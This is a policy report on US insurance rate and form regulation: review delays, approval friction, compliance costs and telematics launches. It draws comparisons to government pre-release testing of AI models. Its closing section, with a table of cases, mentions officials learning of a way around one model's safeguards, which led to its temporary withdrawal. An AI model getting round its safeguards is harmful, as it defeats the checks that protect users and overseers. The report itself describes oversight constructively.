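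Proposition 103 also changed more than the filing rules. It ordered a 20 percent rate cut, made the insurance commissioner an elected official, and required insurers to offer every good driver a discounted policy and to base prices mainly on driving record, miles driven and years of experience. The state's supreme court would not let the 20 percent cut apply to every insurer regardless of its profits. After the crisis years of the late 1980s, California's insurers paid out less in claims per premium dollar than those in other prior approval states. They needed permission to change their prices, but their existing prices earned them a good return, and most of them stayed in the state.

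The Consumer Federation of America estimates that the law saved drivers $61.8 billion, while Grace calculates that Californians paid nearly $66 billion too much between 1990 and 2013. Grace's figure comes from comparing their average spending with that of drivers in Illinois. But California already had the third-highest premiums in the country in 1987, so some of the difference between the two states existed before the law, and a before-and-after comparison would subtract it. By 2013 California had dropped to 23rd, which is hard to reconcile with the law making insurance steadily more expensive, although falling claims explain much of the drop.

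Grace offers a plausible explanation of how approval could keep prices up. An insurer whose costs have fallen has a reason to delay cutting its price if it doubts that regulators will let it raise the price again when costs rise. California's procedure makes insurers more cautious by letting members of the public intervene in a rate case and recover their fees, which can total millions of dollars a year. The state's insurance department says that intervenors have saved consumers money. Grace argues that insurers include something in their filings for intervenors to remove, so that the intervenors can claim a success and the case can end sooner. If Grace is right, some of the savings that intervenors report are reductions from prices that insurers never expected to charge.

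### Hurricanes, wildfires and home insurance

Home insurance is harder to study because one disaster can wipe out years of profits. Florida's experience after Hurricane Andrew in 1992 helps separate the effects of a disaster from those of regulation.

The hurricane cost insurers nearly $35 billion in 2023 dollars. In response, several large companies soon announced that they would sell less in parts of the state or stop taking new customers until they understood the risk better. Florida then limited how many customers an insurer could drop in a year and regulated prices more strictly. In 1992 insurers' rates were close to what an industry data service estimated they would need. By 1996 rates were well below that level in the south of the state, where hurricane risk was greatest.

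Much of the argument was over what insurers could count when setting rates. Insurers wanted to charge enough in calm years to pay for the next major storm, while others thought prices should fall after a year without hurricanes. Insurers and regulators also disagreed about how likely a severe storm was. If the rules exclude the losses an insurer most needs to plan for, it can be left unable to cover its costs even when the regulator approves its filing the day it arrives.

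Between 1992 and 2007 the number of home insurers in Florida fell from 219 to 143. The market share of companies that did at least 90 percent of their business in the state rose from 14.5 percent to 83.3 percent. After four hurricanes in 2004 and 2005, Citizens, the state's insurer of last resort, became the largest home insurer in Florida. The legislature did not make price increases strictly subject to prior approval until 2007. The same law cut Citizens' rates by 10 percent and let it undercut private companies. After the state refused it a 47 percent increase, State Farm, the second-largest home insurer, announced in 2009 that it would leave.

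National insurers had therefore given up most of the market before the state tightened its approval rule. State Farm complained about the regulator's decision rather than how long it took.

Grace sees a similar pattern in California, where wildfires have disrupted the home insurance market, and argues that the regulatory response is driving insurers out of the state. Florida's history suggests separating the effect of regulation from the effect of the fires. Some insurers would sell less after severe fires under any filing rule, while others might stay if their prices could reflect the new risk. California's process, which can hold up a disputed increase for 180 days, may add to the problem, but insurers' withdrawal alone does not show how much.

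### Waiting for a price and being refused one

Tennyson distinguishes two ways regulators hold prices below cost. Rate suppression lowers the overall average price, and rate compression lowers prices for risky customers at the expense of safer ones. A regulator can do either under any filing rule, though prior approval makes it easier. Requiring approval also has effects of its own, through delay, paperwork and uncertainty about the regulator's decision.

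Suppose an insurer charges $1,000 a year for a policy that now costs $1,080 a year to provide. If approval of an 8 percent increase takes six months, the insurer loses about $40 per customer and then breaks even. If the regulator refuses the increase, the insurer loses $80 per customer every year. If leaving the state would cost $200 per customer, the insurer would accept the delay, but it would leave if it expected a refusal to last more than two and a half years.

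A predictable delay need not cost even $40. An insurer that knows approval will take six months can file six months early and project its costs forward, provided the regulator accepts the projection. Delay does harm when costs rise unexpectedly, as repair prices did after the pandemic, because the insurer cannot have filed in advance. If prices keep jumping, the insurer may fall behind again before each rate increase takes effect, and slow approval then has much the same effect as rate suppression.

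Caracciolo found signs of this in Canada, where insurers in provinces with stricter rate rules adjusted their premiums less when claims rose. Alberta, Ontario and the Atlantic provinces generally require approval only for rate changes larger than about 5 percent. The result is consistent with the timing of review affecting premiums, but British Columbia, Manitoba and Saskatchewan, which use file and use, rely mainly on public insurers. These may respond to rising claims differently from private insurers whatever the filing rule.

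The largest effects on availability in these states occurred where prices were suppressed or compressed, or where rules let insurers share the losses on bad risks. These effects include the huge residual markets in Massachusetts and South Carolina, New Jersey's billions in deficits and the national insurers' retreat from Florida. The approval step is linked, less strongly but still credibly, to slower price increases and decreases, and to insurers' reluctance to invest where they cannot predict the regulator's decision. The effect of the wait itself depends on its length, which can be measured from filing records.

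The residual market figures are a poor guide to how regulatory review of an AI model's test results would affect availability, because the regulator doesn't set the model's price. The effects of delay and uncertainty are more relevant. A developer that can't predict when it will get a decision, or what the decision will be, may launch elsewhere first, as an insurer may put its capital into another state. The nearest AI equivalent of a suppressed price would be a required safeguard so expensive, or a restriction on use so tight, that releasing the model would lose money. The developer would then have reason to stay out of the market even if the regulator decided immediately.

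## Filing records: how long review takes and what it changes

From 2019 to 2024, the average car insurance filing in the United States took 60 days to clear a state insurance department. Among the states listed by Milliman, an actuarial consulting firm, the average ranged from 11 days in South Dakota to 242 in California. A state's legal rule is a poor predictor of its average. Regulators grant most car insurance requests in full, but home insurers typically end up with only half the price change their own actuaries say they need. Much of that shortfall may arise before regulators review the filing.

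### The rule and the wait

Milliman calculates its averages from public filings, mainly to help insurers decide where and when to file. The table lists some of them, in days, beside each state's legal rule. The figures for the year to June 2025 come from a newer Milliman edition, and a dash means that edition did not list the state.

| State | Filing rule | Car, 2019–2024 | Car, year to June 2025 | Home, 2019–2024 | Home, year to June 2025 |
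|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Prior approval | 242 | 234 | – | 293 |
| North Carolina | Prior approval | 17 | – | 23 | – |
| Washington | Prior approval | – | 89 | – | – |
| South Carolina | Flex rating | 41 | 54 | 53 | – |
| Texas | File and use | 117 | 170 | 107 | 205 |
| Colorado | File and use | – | 138 | 368 | – |
| Illinois | Use and file | 24 | 33 | – | 32 |
| Wisconsin | Use and file | – | 9 | – | 11 |
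| Countrywide | Mixed | 60 | 67 | 65 | 76 |

A state's filing rule predicts the wait reasonably well only in Illinois and Wisconsin, where the rules are lightest. Insurers need approval in both California and North Carolina, but the average wait for car insurance is 14 times as long in California. Texas and Colorado are both file-and-use states, yet the Texas average is almost twice the national average and Colorado has the longest wait in the table.

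Part of the explanation is what Milliman counts as approval. Some departments never formally approve a filing, so Milliman includes filings marked "acknowledged," "filed" or "reviewed." The 117 days in Texas therefore measure how long the department took to close the file, and an insurer may have charged the new rate throughout. In California, an insurer generally could not charge the new rate until the 242 days had passed.

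Another reason North Carolina's short average is misleading is that insurers there make their main requests for car and home rates jointly, through a rate bureau. Many of the filings from individual companies probably request smaller departures that a reviewer can check quickly against those shared rates.

Legal deadlines do not predict review times much better. Washington's commissioner has 30 days to disapprove a rate, or 45 with notice, but reviews there took an average of 89 days. A deadline protects an insurer less than it seems to if the regulator can disapprove a filing it hasn't finished reviewing. The insurer may then prefer to allow more time, or to withdraw the filing and start again.

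The averages have other weaknesses. Milliman sorts filings by year of approval, so a department looks slower in a year when it clears its oldest cases and faster when it leaves them pending. This may have contributed to the swings in Colorado, where the home insurance average rose from 330 days in 2019 to 636 in 2021, then fell to 141 in 2024. A single complex filing can also change a small state's average substantially. The averages exclude filings that insurers withdrew or regulators refused.

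### Why the waits have grown

According to the Insurance Research Council's *Rate Regulation in Personal Auto Insurance*, the average car insurance filing took 39 days in 2010 and 54 in 2023, an increase of about 40 percent. The industry-funded council says the longer waits have led to inadequate rates and weaker competition. That conclusion deserves more caution than the count of days, since Milliman also found an increase, from 49 days in 2019 to 69 in 2024.

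One might expect that insurers had simply filed more often. But the Insurance Research Council's *IRC Study Shows Disparities in Rate Regulation for Personal Auto Insurance* reports about 10,200 filings a year throughout the period, "without much variance." The number open at any moment is roughly the number that arrive each day multiplied by the days each one takes:

**open filings = yearly filings ÷ 365 × average days**

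With 10,200 filings a year, an average review time of 39 days implies about 1,090 open filings at any given time, and an average of 54 days implies about 1,510. So the national backlog grew by nearly 40% even though insurers submitted no more filings than before.

The national total of filings can hold steady while filings surge in particular states, and each filing can also become harder to review. Both happened in Nevada. In Actuarial Review's *The Search for the Rate Filing Fast Lane*, Gennady Stolyarov, the lead property and casualty actuary at the state's insurance division, recalls that around early 2022 many insurers began filing two to four times a year and asking for larger increases than before, while the division was losing experienced staff. Milliman's average review time for car insurance filings in Nevada doubled from 46 days in 2021 to 92 in 2022, then reached 124 in 2023.

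Stolyarov compares the queue to a road where every car can drive at the speed limit until there are too many cars, and then they all slow down. The queue formula predicts the same slowdown in an office near its capacity. Hiring more people helps only gradually, because new reviewers need time to learn a department's history and precedents. Nevada's average had fallen to 65 days by the first half of 2025.

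Each round of questions lengthens the review. Dorothy Andrews, a behavioural scientist at NAIC, told Actuarial Review that some filings go through six or seven rounds, with a month or two between them, and can take up to a year. Electronic filing saves time on delivery and handling, but a reviewer still has to read the answers.

ZestyAI, which sells software for analysing filings, examined 20,183 approved filings from the year to May 8, 2026, for its report *Approval Velocity 2026* (2026). According to Recamara's *44% of US rate filings draw a regulator objection, report finds*, the median car insurance filing took 9 days if the regulator raised no objection and 52 days if it did. For home insurance, the medians were 13 and 56 days. About half the filings in each line drew at least one objection.

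Those 43-day gaps overstate the effect of the questions, since filings that draw objections are presumably larger or more complicated and would take longer anyway. But insurers could prevent some of the delay. ZestyAI's Bryan Rehor says regulators ask many of the same questions from one filing to the next. According to Actuarial Review, a Milliman team that analysed objection letters found that regulators often complained that insurers had left out details or had not followed instructions.

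Rehor told Insurance Journal (*Regulator Objections Quantified*, 2026) that an insurer with a filing under objection is selling at a rate "it has already demonstrated is inadequate." But the regulator is still deciding whether the insurer has demonstrated this.

Delay can also create more work for the reviewer. An insurer sets a rate for a particular future period, using a forecast of how claims will change. If approval comes much later than expected, the forecast is out of date and the insurer may need to revise the rate and file again.

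California's recent record shows how hard it is to shorten review times by setting a deadline. The Insurance Research Council's *Regulatory Delays and Disparities Challenge the Homeowners Insurance Market* (2025) reports an average wait of 321 days for home insurance filings there in 2024, twice the 2018 figure, while Milliman's figure for 2024 is 299 days. Recamara reports that a 2024 bulletin required the state's insurance department to review complete filings within 60 days. In the first half of 2025, the average was still 268 days. A deadline that applies only to complete filings also gives a busy department a reason to classify filings as incomplete.

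Insurers plan around these differences. Milliman advises companies that want to launch quickly to file first in the faster states, which tend to be smaller markets, and to use what they learn there to support their filings elsewhere. Customers in the slower states then get the product later, but their regulators can see evidence from real use.

### How often regulators cut a request

In 2010, 17 percent of car insurance filings received less than the insurer had requested, according to the Insurance Research Council. By 2023 the share was 27 percent, and the average gap between the requested and approved change had grown by about 2 percentage points. For home insurance, the council found that this share rose by more than 10 percentage points between 2010 and 2024.

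Regulators may have become stricter, or insurers may have asked for more. When repair costs rise quickly, insurers file for larger increases, and a regulator who would have accepted 4 percent may not accept 12. The council's summary figures are consistent with either explanation. They also imply that even in 2023, insurers got at least what they had asked for in nearly three-quarters of car insurance filings.

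Withdrawals are rarer. The council reports that they grew by about 40 percent from 2010 to 2023, but the shares in its summary rose from 1.9 to 2.4 percent of filings, an increase of only about a quarter. At 10,200 filings a year, 2.4 percent is about 245 withdrawals. Some insurers probably withdrew to avoid a formal refusal, but others may have found a mistake or decided they no longer needed the change.

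### What insurers need and what they get

A comparison of requests with approvals misses anything that insurers decided not to request. Oh, Sen and Tenekedjieva (2022), in *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance*, used a different yardstick. They took home insurance filings from 2009 to 2019, covering 49 states and the District of Columbia, and compared the change each insurer received with its "target," the change it said it needed to meet its actuarial goals:

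**rate ratio = rate change received ÷ target rate change**

The median ratio of the approved rate increase to the increase the insurer's actuaries calculated it needed was 0.5. This ratio doesn't isolate the regulator's effect, because an insurer may request less than its actuaries calculate. Suppose the actuaries calculate that an insurer needs a 12 percent increase, the insurer files for 8 percent, and the regulator allows 6 percent. The ratio is 0.5, although the regulator cut only a quarter of the request. The ratio would also be 0.5 if the insurer had filed for 6 percent and received all of it.

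The council's figures for car insurance suggest that insurers often ask for less than their target and get what they ask for, so a median of 0.5 does not mean that regulators halve the typical request. An insurer might ask for less because it expects regulators to refuse more, but it might also fear losing customers to a cheaper competitor. A low ratio is evidence of regulation's effect only if it differs between states in ways that competition cannot explain.

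Oh and colleagues subtracted each state's average ratio from 1 to get a measure of "friction," so a state with an average ratio of 0.7 has a friction of 0.3. They then sorted the states into three equal groups. Friction measures the outcome of the whole system, including the filing rule, limits on what insurers may count as a cost, and how strict the regulator is. California and North Carolina are both in the group with the most friction. North Carolina may review filings quickly by Milliman's count, but a quick decision can still go against the insurer.

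The measure would be misleading if insurers in strict states exaggerated their targets as a bargaining tactic. An insurer that needs 5 percent, claims to need 10 and receives 5 would seem heavily regulated even though it got what it needed. Oh and colleagues looked for signs of this and found little. Insurers earned lower underwriting profits in strict states, which would be surprising if they were getting all they needed there. Their targets also responded to past losses about equally in strict and lenient states. Oh and colleagues then recalculated friction in three other ways, including one that replaced the stated targets with targets predicted from past losses. The results correlated closely with the original measure, at 0.84 on average.

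### The same insurer under different regulators

An insurer in California may differ from one in Virginia in size, finances and customers. Oh and colleagues avoided much of this problem by following insurers that operate in several states. Leaving out the middle group of states, their test has this form:

**rate change = a × last year's losses + b × last year's losses × lenient state + other factors**

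"Lenient state" equals 1 in the least strict group of states and 0 in the strictest, so b measures how much more an insurer's prices respond to losses in the least strict group than in the strictest. The other factors include a separate baseline for each insurer in each state and for each state in each year.

The *Journal of Finance* version, also titled *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance*, concludes that insurers do not adjust their rates in highly regulated states and compensate by raising them in less regulated ones. It strengthens the case with an instrumental variable, a statistical method that isolates the differences in strictness that come from states' written rules. This helps because an insurer that exaggerates its target still has no control over those rules. The method is valid only if the rules are related to prices through regulation alone, and not through other differences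 between strict and lenient states.

The 2022 draft indicates the size of the cross-subsidy. After large losses in other states, the average insurer raised its rates in lenient states by an extra 0.94 percent a year, more than a quarter of the usual annual increase of 3.3 percent. Losses in strict or moderately strict states had this effect, but losses in other lenient states did not.

That pattern helps to rule out the possibility that insurers were simply responding to new information about risk. An insurer might learn something about fire risk in Oregon from a wildfire in California, and would then have good reason to charge more in Oregon. But insurers should also learn about risk from losses in lenient states, and those losses did not affect rates elsewhere in the same way. New information about risk also would not affect only the insurers that had lost money.

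Oh and colleagues tested this more closely in 514 ZIP codes along the borders between 11 pairs of states, each with a strict state on one side and a lenient one on the other. Homes a few miles apart face nearly the same storms, so a large difference in price is harder to attribute to the weather. To keep the product constant, the researchers compared quotes for $350,000 of coverage with a $1,000 deductible on a 30-year-old house.

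Prices averaged 14 percent less on the strict side of state borders. That difference alone is weak evidence, since building codes, lawsuits and repair costs can also change at a state line. Price changes over time are better evidence. When both sides of a border had unusually heavy losses in the same year, prices rose by 4 to 6 percent more on the lenient side. After a disaster in a distant strict state, insurers with substantial business there raised prices by 3 to 6 percent more on the lenient side than on the strict side. The border sample covers only some of the larger insurers, but its results match the comparison across all states.

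This looks like a benefit for homeowners in strict states, at least while insurers stay. According to the draft, few left. In an average year, 0.17 percent of large insurers and 0.44 percent of small ones stopped selling home insurance in a state where they operated. Insurers cancelled or declined to renew 3.3 percent of policies a year, a share only 0.2 percentage points higher in strict states.

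The published version of *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance* is more pessimistic than the draft, and concludes that the growing gap between prices and risk is leading more insurers to leave highly regulated states. Both findings could be right about different periods. An insurer might accept low prices in one state for years while it can recover the money elsewhere, then leave when losses grow or its finances weaken. The draft's filings end in 2019, and even then Oh and colleagues noted signs that insurance was rapidly becoming harder to get in California.

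Counting exits can also miss insurers that avoid review without leaving. They can move customers into the "surplus lines" market, which covers risks that ordinary insurers decline. Recamara notes that insurers in this market do not go through the same rate review. The Insurance Research Council found that this market had grown for home insurance, particularly in prior approval states. Some of those states are also heavily exposed to disasters, so the filing rule may not be the main cause.

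### Why insurers ask for approval they do not need

Oh and colleagues report that insurers typically seek approval before using a rate, even in states that do not require it. If a regulator rejects a rate already in use, the insurer has to restore the old one and refund customers, which people in the industry told the researchers was prohibitively expensive.

This observation is based on conversations, not a count of filings, and the refund cannot be the whole explanation. An insurer with 100,000 policies at $1,000 each might start charging 8 percent more on the day it files. If renewals are spread evenly through the year and the regulator rejects the increase after 120 days, about 33,000 customers will have paid an extra $80. A full refund would total $2.6 million, which the insurer would not have collected if it had waited for the decision.

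The real losses are the cost of correcting 33,000 bills, the customers who left because of the higher price, and any damage to relations with the regulator who will judge the next filing. Let c be those losses per customer and p the chance of rejection. Waiting is the better choice when:

**p × c > (1 − p) × $80**

c would have to exceed $720 if the chance of rejection were 10 percent, but only $80 if it were 50 percent. Seeking approval voluntarily therefore makes the most sense when an insurer cannot predict what the regulator will accept.

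The pressure to wait also depends on the legal remedy. Most file-and-use states do not make a late disapproval retroactive, so the pressure should be strongest where the regulator can order refunds, as in Florida. If a legislature strengthens the remedy to make late review safer, companies may respond by asking the regulator before they use a new rate, much as a voluntary review of AI models can come to work like approval.

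If insurers wait for the regulator's answer before using new rates, a file-and-use rule can become prior approval in practice, without some of its protections. An insurer that waits by choice usually has no deemer clause to end the wait, because the law doesn't require approval in the first place. If many Texas insurers do this, part of the state's 117-day average for car insurance is a delay to new prices. A study that classed Texas as a state without prior approval would then underestimate both how long its insurers wait and the difference between the two systems.

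### What a low rejection rate can show

A low rejection rate means that the department seldom blocks a proposed price by formally refusing it, but the department could be reviewing filings carefully or approving them with little scrutiny. Insurers may also have learned what the department will accept, and so never file for more.

California's hearing threshold could lead insurers to request smaller increases. An article from Columbia Business School, citing research by Boomhower and colleagues, describes the prospect of a public hearing on increases above 7 percent as effectively a price cap. An insurer that needs 8 percent might file for 6.9 percent and receive it in full. The rule would have lowered the increase by more than a percentage point, but a study of rejected filings would miss this because the request was approved.

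A high objection rate does not prove that review is careful, either. A department can write to an insurer three times about a missing form and never question the insurer's forecast of claims. The Massachusetts regulator who accepted unsupported profit targets in 2008 had held hearings and received every filing on time. ZestyAI's and Milliman's figures cover only approved filings, so they cannot be used to measure how often regulators refuse one.

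Researchers could get better evidence by comparing an insurer's first submission with the version the department approved, and recording whether each change affected the price or only the paperwork. They could also study departments that lose staff while the law stays the same. If insurers then request higher rates and get them, the earlier reviewers were restraining prices, even if they had rejected nothing. If requests and approvals stay the same, the review probably had little effect on prices.

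## Effects on compliance costs and new products

Researchers have studied review's effects on new products less than its effects on prices, availability or queues. A filing record shows when a regulator approved a product, but not what an insurer dropped, simplified or never proposed. The evidence is better on what review costs insurers, and those costs affect how many new products they can afford to try.

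A new insurance product usually needs new contract wording as well as a price. This wording is called a policy form, and state review of it is called form regulation. Texas reviews forms to keep out unfair or misleading terms, while Arkansas sets minimum standards to make policies easier to read. States can also require or ban particular terms. Filing rules for forms, like those for prices, range from prior approval to no filing at all, but many states are stricter about forms. Form regulation resembles review of AI test results more closely than price regulation does, because the reviewer judges what the product will do rather than its price.

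### What strict review of wording costs

Liu (2019), in *Policy Form and Rate Regulation in the Property-Liability Insurance Market*, a doctoral dissertation, estimated the cost of form regulation in a study with Tyler Leverty. Insurers don't report their spending on compliance separately. The study therefore used their general expenses, which include filing fees and the salaries of compliance staff along with unrelated costs such as rent and advertising. In simplified form, it estimated:

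**general expenses ÷ premiums = a + b × share of premiums under strict form rules + other factors**

The data covered 2,813 insurers in 14 lines of business from 1992 to 2014. An insurer's exposure to strict rules, meaning those that require prior approval, varied by state, by line and over time. Wisconsin, for example, required prior approval of forms in 14 lines in 1992 but only one in 2014, while Illinois did not require it in any line in either year. Some insurers also did part of their business without a state licence, which exempted that part from form rules.

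In a given line of insurance, the average insurer collected 58 percent of its premiums under strict form rules. These rules raised its expenses by about 0.6 percent of premiums, or 3.1 percent of its general expenses. Liu estimates the cost at $265,000 a year per insurer in each line, and $1.8 billion a year for the industry.

Almost all of the effect came from insurers that wrote less than about $5 million of premiums a year in a line of insurance. The effect was not significantly different from zero for larger operations. An insurer can use an approved form for any number of customers, so a large insurer spends very little per policy on approval.

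The $1.8 billion figure is therefore doubtful, because it applies the 0.6 percent to an average line with $44 million of premiums, far above the size at which the effect disappeared. For a $5 million line, 0.6 percent is about $30,000. If every insurer paid that much in every line, the industry's total would be about $200 million. Liu, however, describes the estimate as a lower bound, partly because the comparison treats file and use as lenient, although insurers still have to prepare those filings.

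To test whether chance could explain the result, the study randomly reassigned which states counted as strict 1,000 times. None of these reassignments produced a main result close to the real one, but their average effect was still about a quarter as large. Some of that average may reflect the real effect, because each reassignment kept the true number of strict states in every insurance line and year.

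In personal insurance, such as car and home policies, strict rules on policy forms raised insurers' general expenses by 12.6 percent. The result for commercial insurance was weaker and depended on the statistical model. Prior approval of rates had no clear effect on expenses once the study controlled for differences between lines of insurance.

None of this measures the benefits of form regulation, such as fewer misleading contracts. Higher expenses also don't always mean higher prices. Liu cites a study of Germany's 1994 deregulation, in which Berry-Stölzle and Born found that form regulation had raised prices in highly competitive lines but lowered them in others.

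### Cheaper filing on the same schedule

Insurers used to copy and mail their filings to each state. The System for Electronic Rate and Form Filing (SERFF), which state regulators launched through NAIC in 1998, put the process online. An insurer can look up a state's requirements, upload its documents, answer the reviewer's questions and submit corrections in one place. In the first year, 16 insurers used it to make 294 filings in eight states.

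Between 2007 and 2014, 28 states made SERFF compulsory for property and liability insurance. *Does Technology Adoption Save Regulatory Compliance Costs?* (Leverty and Liu, 2019) uses the different start dates to estimate how much the requirement reduced compliance costs. It follows 2,813 insurers from 1992 to 2014 and controls for how much of their business was under prior approval.

The quarter of affected insurers with the most exposure had at least 64 percent of a line's premiums in states that required SERFF, and they saved 5.4 percent of general expenses. Leverty and Liu value this at $442,000 a year per line, again assuming a line of average size. Insurers with less than a tenth of their premiums in those states saved nothing, and in one version of the model their expenses rose by about 4 percent. They had to train staff and perhaps upgrade their computers for only a few filings, while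 still filing on paper elsewhere.

The 5.4 percent estimate may be too low, because more than 1,400 insurers had licences to use SERFF before any state required it, and some of the savings probably came before the mandates and were not measured. Or it may be too high. By March 2009, about 85 percent of all product filings already went through the system, according to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, and ten of the 28 states introduced their mandates after that year. Moving the remaining paper filings online seems unlikely to have saved so much, and other changes in those states may have contributed.

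Even so, the result suggests that governments can reduce the cost of disclosure without delaying it. SERFF changed how insurers filed, but prior approval states still required approval before insurers used a rate, and use-and-file states still let them file afterwards. An AI developer that reports the same tests to several governments could also save money if those governments agreed on one format.

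Electronic filing changed the review itself less. NAIC and some regulators told GAO that insurers made far fewer errors in their submissions and that many more filings passed without revision. But reviewers kept their "desk drawer" rules, unwritten practices that vary by department. Car insurance reviews also took longer in 2023 than in 2010, even though more states had begun requiring SERFF.

### Did telematics arrive later?

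There is little direct evidence on launch dates. Liu summarises a 2002 study by Butler, which used 1999 records from a single national commercial insurer and found a longer gap between filing a form and selling the product in states with strict form rules.

Telematics car insurance is a broader test. A device records how someone drives, and the insurer offers discounts for safe driving. Progressive launched its programme in six states in 2008 and had reached 43 by 2012, and four other large insurers followed.

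Reimers and Shiller (2018), in *Welfare Implications of Proprietary Data Collection*, compared the launch dates of all five insurers across states. On average, telematics arrived 0.52 years later in states with prior approval of rates. It arrived 0.80 years earlier in states whose regulators had said in 2003 that such insurance was legal.

The half-year delay is uncertain, with a 95 percent margin of error from about a month earlier to 13 months later. The comparison controlled only for those two features of state law and for differences between the insurers, so prior approval states might have received telematics later for other reasons, such as the size of their markets. Reimers and Shiller predicted launch dates mainly to study profits, and did not set out to measure the effect of approval.

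Their account of Pennsylvania shows how such a delay can build up. Progressive filed in August 2010, answered the regulator's questions in October and received approval in December. The approved rates took effect on March 18, 2011, and sales began nine days later. The review took only about four of the seven months between filing and launch.

Progressive's patents also kept competitors out at first. Most competitors launched only around the time of a 2011 law that made patents easier to challenge. The patents delayed them by two years or more, much longer than the average delay associated with prior approval.

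A short delay can still matter to an insurer if the regulator clears a competitor first. The first company to offer telematics in a state initially raised its profits there by about 14 percent, while later entrants had no significant gain. The advantage almost vanished after three or four competitors had entered. The published version of the paper, *The Impacts of Telematics on Competition and Consumer Behavior in Insurance*, also concludes that entry eroded the early profits. So if two insurers file in the same month, the order in which the regulator clears them could decide which one earns the extra profit.

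Delaying a telematics programme can also harm drivers. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) found that drivers who chose monitoring became 30 percent safer while monitored. Reimers and Shiller estimate that each additional insurer offering telematics reduced the number of vehicles in fatal accidents by 1.6 percent. In a state with 1,000 such vehicles a year, delaying one programme by half a year would mean about eight more. However, the effect faded after about three years, so a delay may postpone much of the benefit rather than eliminate it.

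The longest delay has come from a limit on what insurers may use to set prices. California still does not allow car insurance rates based on driving data, 18 years after Progressive first launched them. Capitol Weekly's *Driving data bill stalls…again* (2026) reports that a bill to permit them died in a Senate committee in August. The state's insurance department said the bill would let insurers avoid responsibility for violations by outside data companies. The department also estimated that it would need 14 more staff, at about $3.6 million a year by the third year. One senator thought this cost was probably why the bill stalled, although it comes to about 13 cents a year for each of California's 28 million licensed drivers.

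### One filing for many states

At a hearing recorded in the House Financial Services Committee's *Insurance Product Approval* (2001), a congressman said insurance executives had complained that getting a new policy approved nationally could take 18 months or longer. The chairman said one company waited an average of 305 days for approval of a new liability product in Louisiana. These complaints came from a hearing about reform, so they probably describe some of the worst cases.

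Dealing with many regulators also costs money. An earlier study by Leverty, described in the University of Iowa's *UI research*, found that ordinary insurers spent an average of $74,500 on compliance each time they entered another state.

The states first tried a voluntary system in which an insurer could make one filing and get an answer within 45 days. Ten states took part, but insurers showed little interest. In 2002 GAO reported that many observers thought this was because companies still had to meet each state's separate requirements on top of the shared ones.

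The states then created the Interstate Insurance Compact, whose commission writes common standards for life insurance, annuities, disability income and long-term care insurance. The commission began reviewing filings in 2007. Once it approves a product, the insurer can sell that product in every member state. By August 2021 the Compact had 45 states, plus Puerto Rico and Washington, D.C. (Hilton, 2021, *Delaware The 45th State To Join The Insurance Compact*).

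The Insurance Compact's *Seven Years of Expedited Review* (2026) reports 1,223 approvals through its fast track since 2019. Approval took an average of 11.5 business days in 2026, down from 15 in the previous two years. That is far shorter than 18 months, but the fast track is for experienced filers and selected products. The Compact has very probably shortened the wait for national approval. However, the figures have no comparison group and measure time to approval rather than launch, so they cannot show how much sooner customers got new products or whether insurers developed more of them.

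Consumer groups told GAO that the Compact had made review less open. Some states publish filings while they are under review, but the Compact publishes them only after approval, when outsiders can no longer help stop a harmful product. Regulators also doubted that the Compact's approach would work for property and casualty insurance, where risks and liability laws differ from state to state.

### Launching first where review is fast

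Without a shared reviewer, an insurer has to decide where to file first. Milliman advises starting in the fast states for a quick launch, which brings in premiums and claims data sooner. It also lets the insurer correct its product before filing in stricter states, where it might wait months for permission to fix an early mistake. A start-up can also find out whether it is attracting the customers it expected before it pays for the next round of filings.

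Reviewers can learn from earlier launches too. In a 2014 filing in Alaska, Progressive included national results for its telematics programme. According to Reimers and Shiller, claims for the safest group of drivers came to 30.7 percent of their premiums, less than half the industry average, even though those drivers had received the largest discounts. A reviewer could hardly have learned this from a forecast made before the first launch.

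But regulators learn little from early use unless someone collects and shares the results. Maryland's insurance regulator examined telematics programmes in the state between 2021 and 2023, more than a decade after Progressive's first launches. Bailey's *Last Holdout* compares the regulator's findings with the promises made in California's debate. Insurers typically advertise discounts of up to 40 percent, but only 31 percent of Maryland's participants paid less, while 24 percent paid between 0.4 and 42.5 percent more. California's legislators could learn about these increases from Maryland's results, before any Californians had paid them.

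The first customers therefore get the product's benefits sooner, but they also take a risk that benefits people in other states. Drivers in Maryland could at least decline to take part. Volunteers may also differ from later customers. Jin and Vasserman found that safer drivers were more likely to choose monitoring, so early results can overstate how well a product will work for everyone.

A small first market is also poor at revealing rare problems. If a problem affects a share r of customers independently, the chance of seeing it at least once among n customers is:

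**1 − (1 − r)ⁿ**

An insurer with 2,000 early customers has an 86 percent chance of seeing a problem that affects one customer in 1,000, but only a 2 percent chance of seeing a problem that affects one in 100,000. A first year without problems in a small state is therefore good evidence against common faults but almost no evidence against rare ones.

Milliman also describes the opposite strategy, for insurers that want to launch everywhere at about the same time. These insurers file first in the slowest states, which usually demand the most evidence, and can build any changes those reviewers require into the national version. Customers in lightly regulated states then get a product that a stricter regulator has already examined, but that regulator has to judge it without results from real use.

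Regulators in many states have approved certain property risk scores in advance, so insurers that use them do not each have to justify them again, according to a PropertyCasualty360 article by an adviser at Guidewire, an insurance software company. The adviser argues that this speeds up adoption, but gives no launch dates to show by how much.

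## How government review of AI models has worked so far

Government testers in the United States and Britain have examined dozens of AI models since 2023, some before release. Developers have mostly handed the models over by agreement, because neither country legally requires it. Only a handful of cases are documented, far too few to calculate averages like those Milliman produces from insurance filings. In the two best-known cases, both from June 2026, one developer took two models off the market for 19 days and another delayed a public launch by 13 days. Neither the companies nor the government has explained in detail what officials objected to.

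| Case | What reviewers saw, and when | What changed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | US testers had early access, then tested the released product | OpenAI fixed two security flaws | One business day after the report |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US officials reportedly learned of a way around the safeguards, and acted three days after release | Anthropic added cyber safeguards | 19 days off the market |
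| GPT-5.6, June and July 2026 | US testers had the models before the public launch | "Many changes," without details | 13-day delay |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK testers did not receive the model | Nothing known | US reportedly dropped its request within about 17 days |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | The public got a model card after release | xAI had already corrected faults that users found | Six weeks |
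| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's own testers, before release | OpenAI shelved the model | A successor came out in November |

### Voluntary testing in Washington and London

The main US government body that tests AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with it in August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026.

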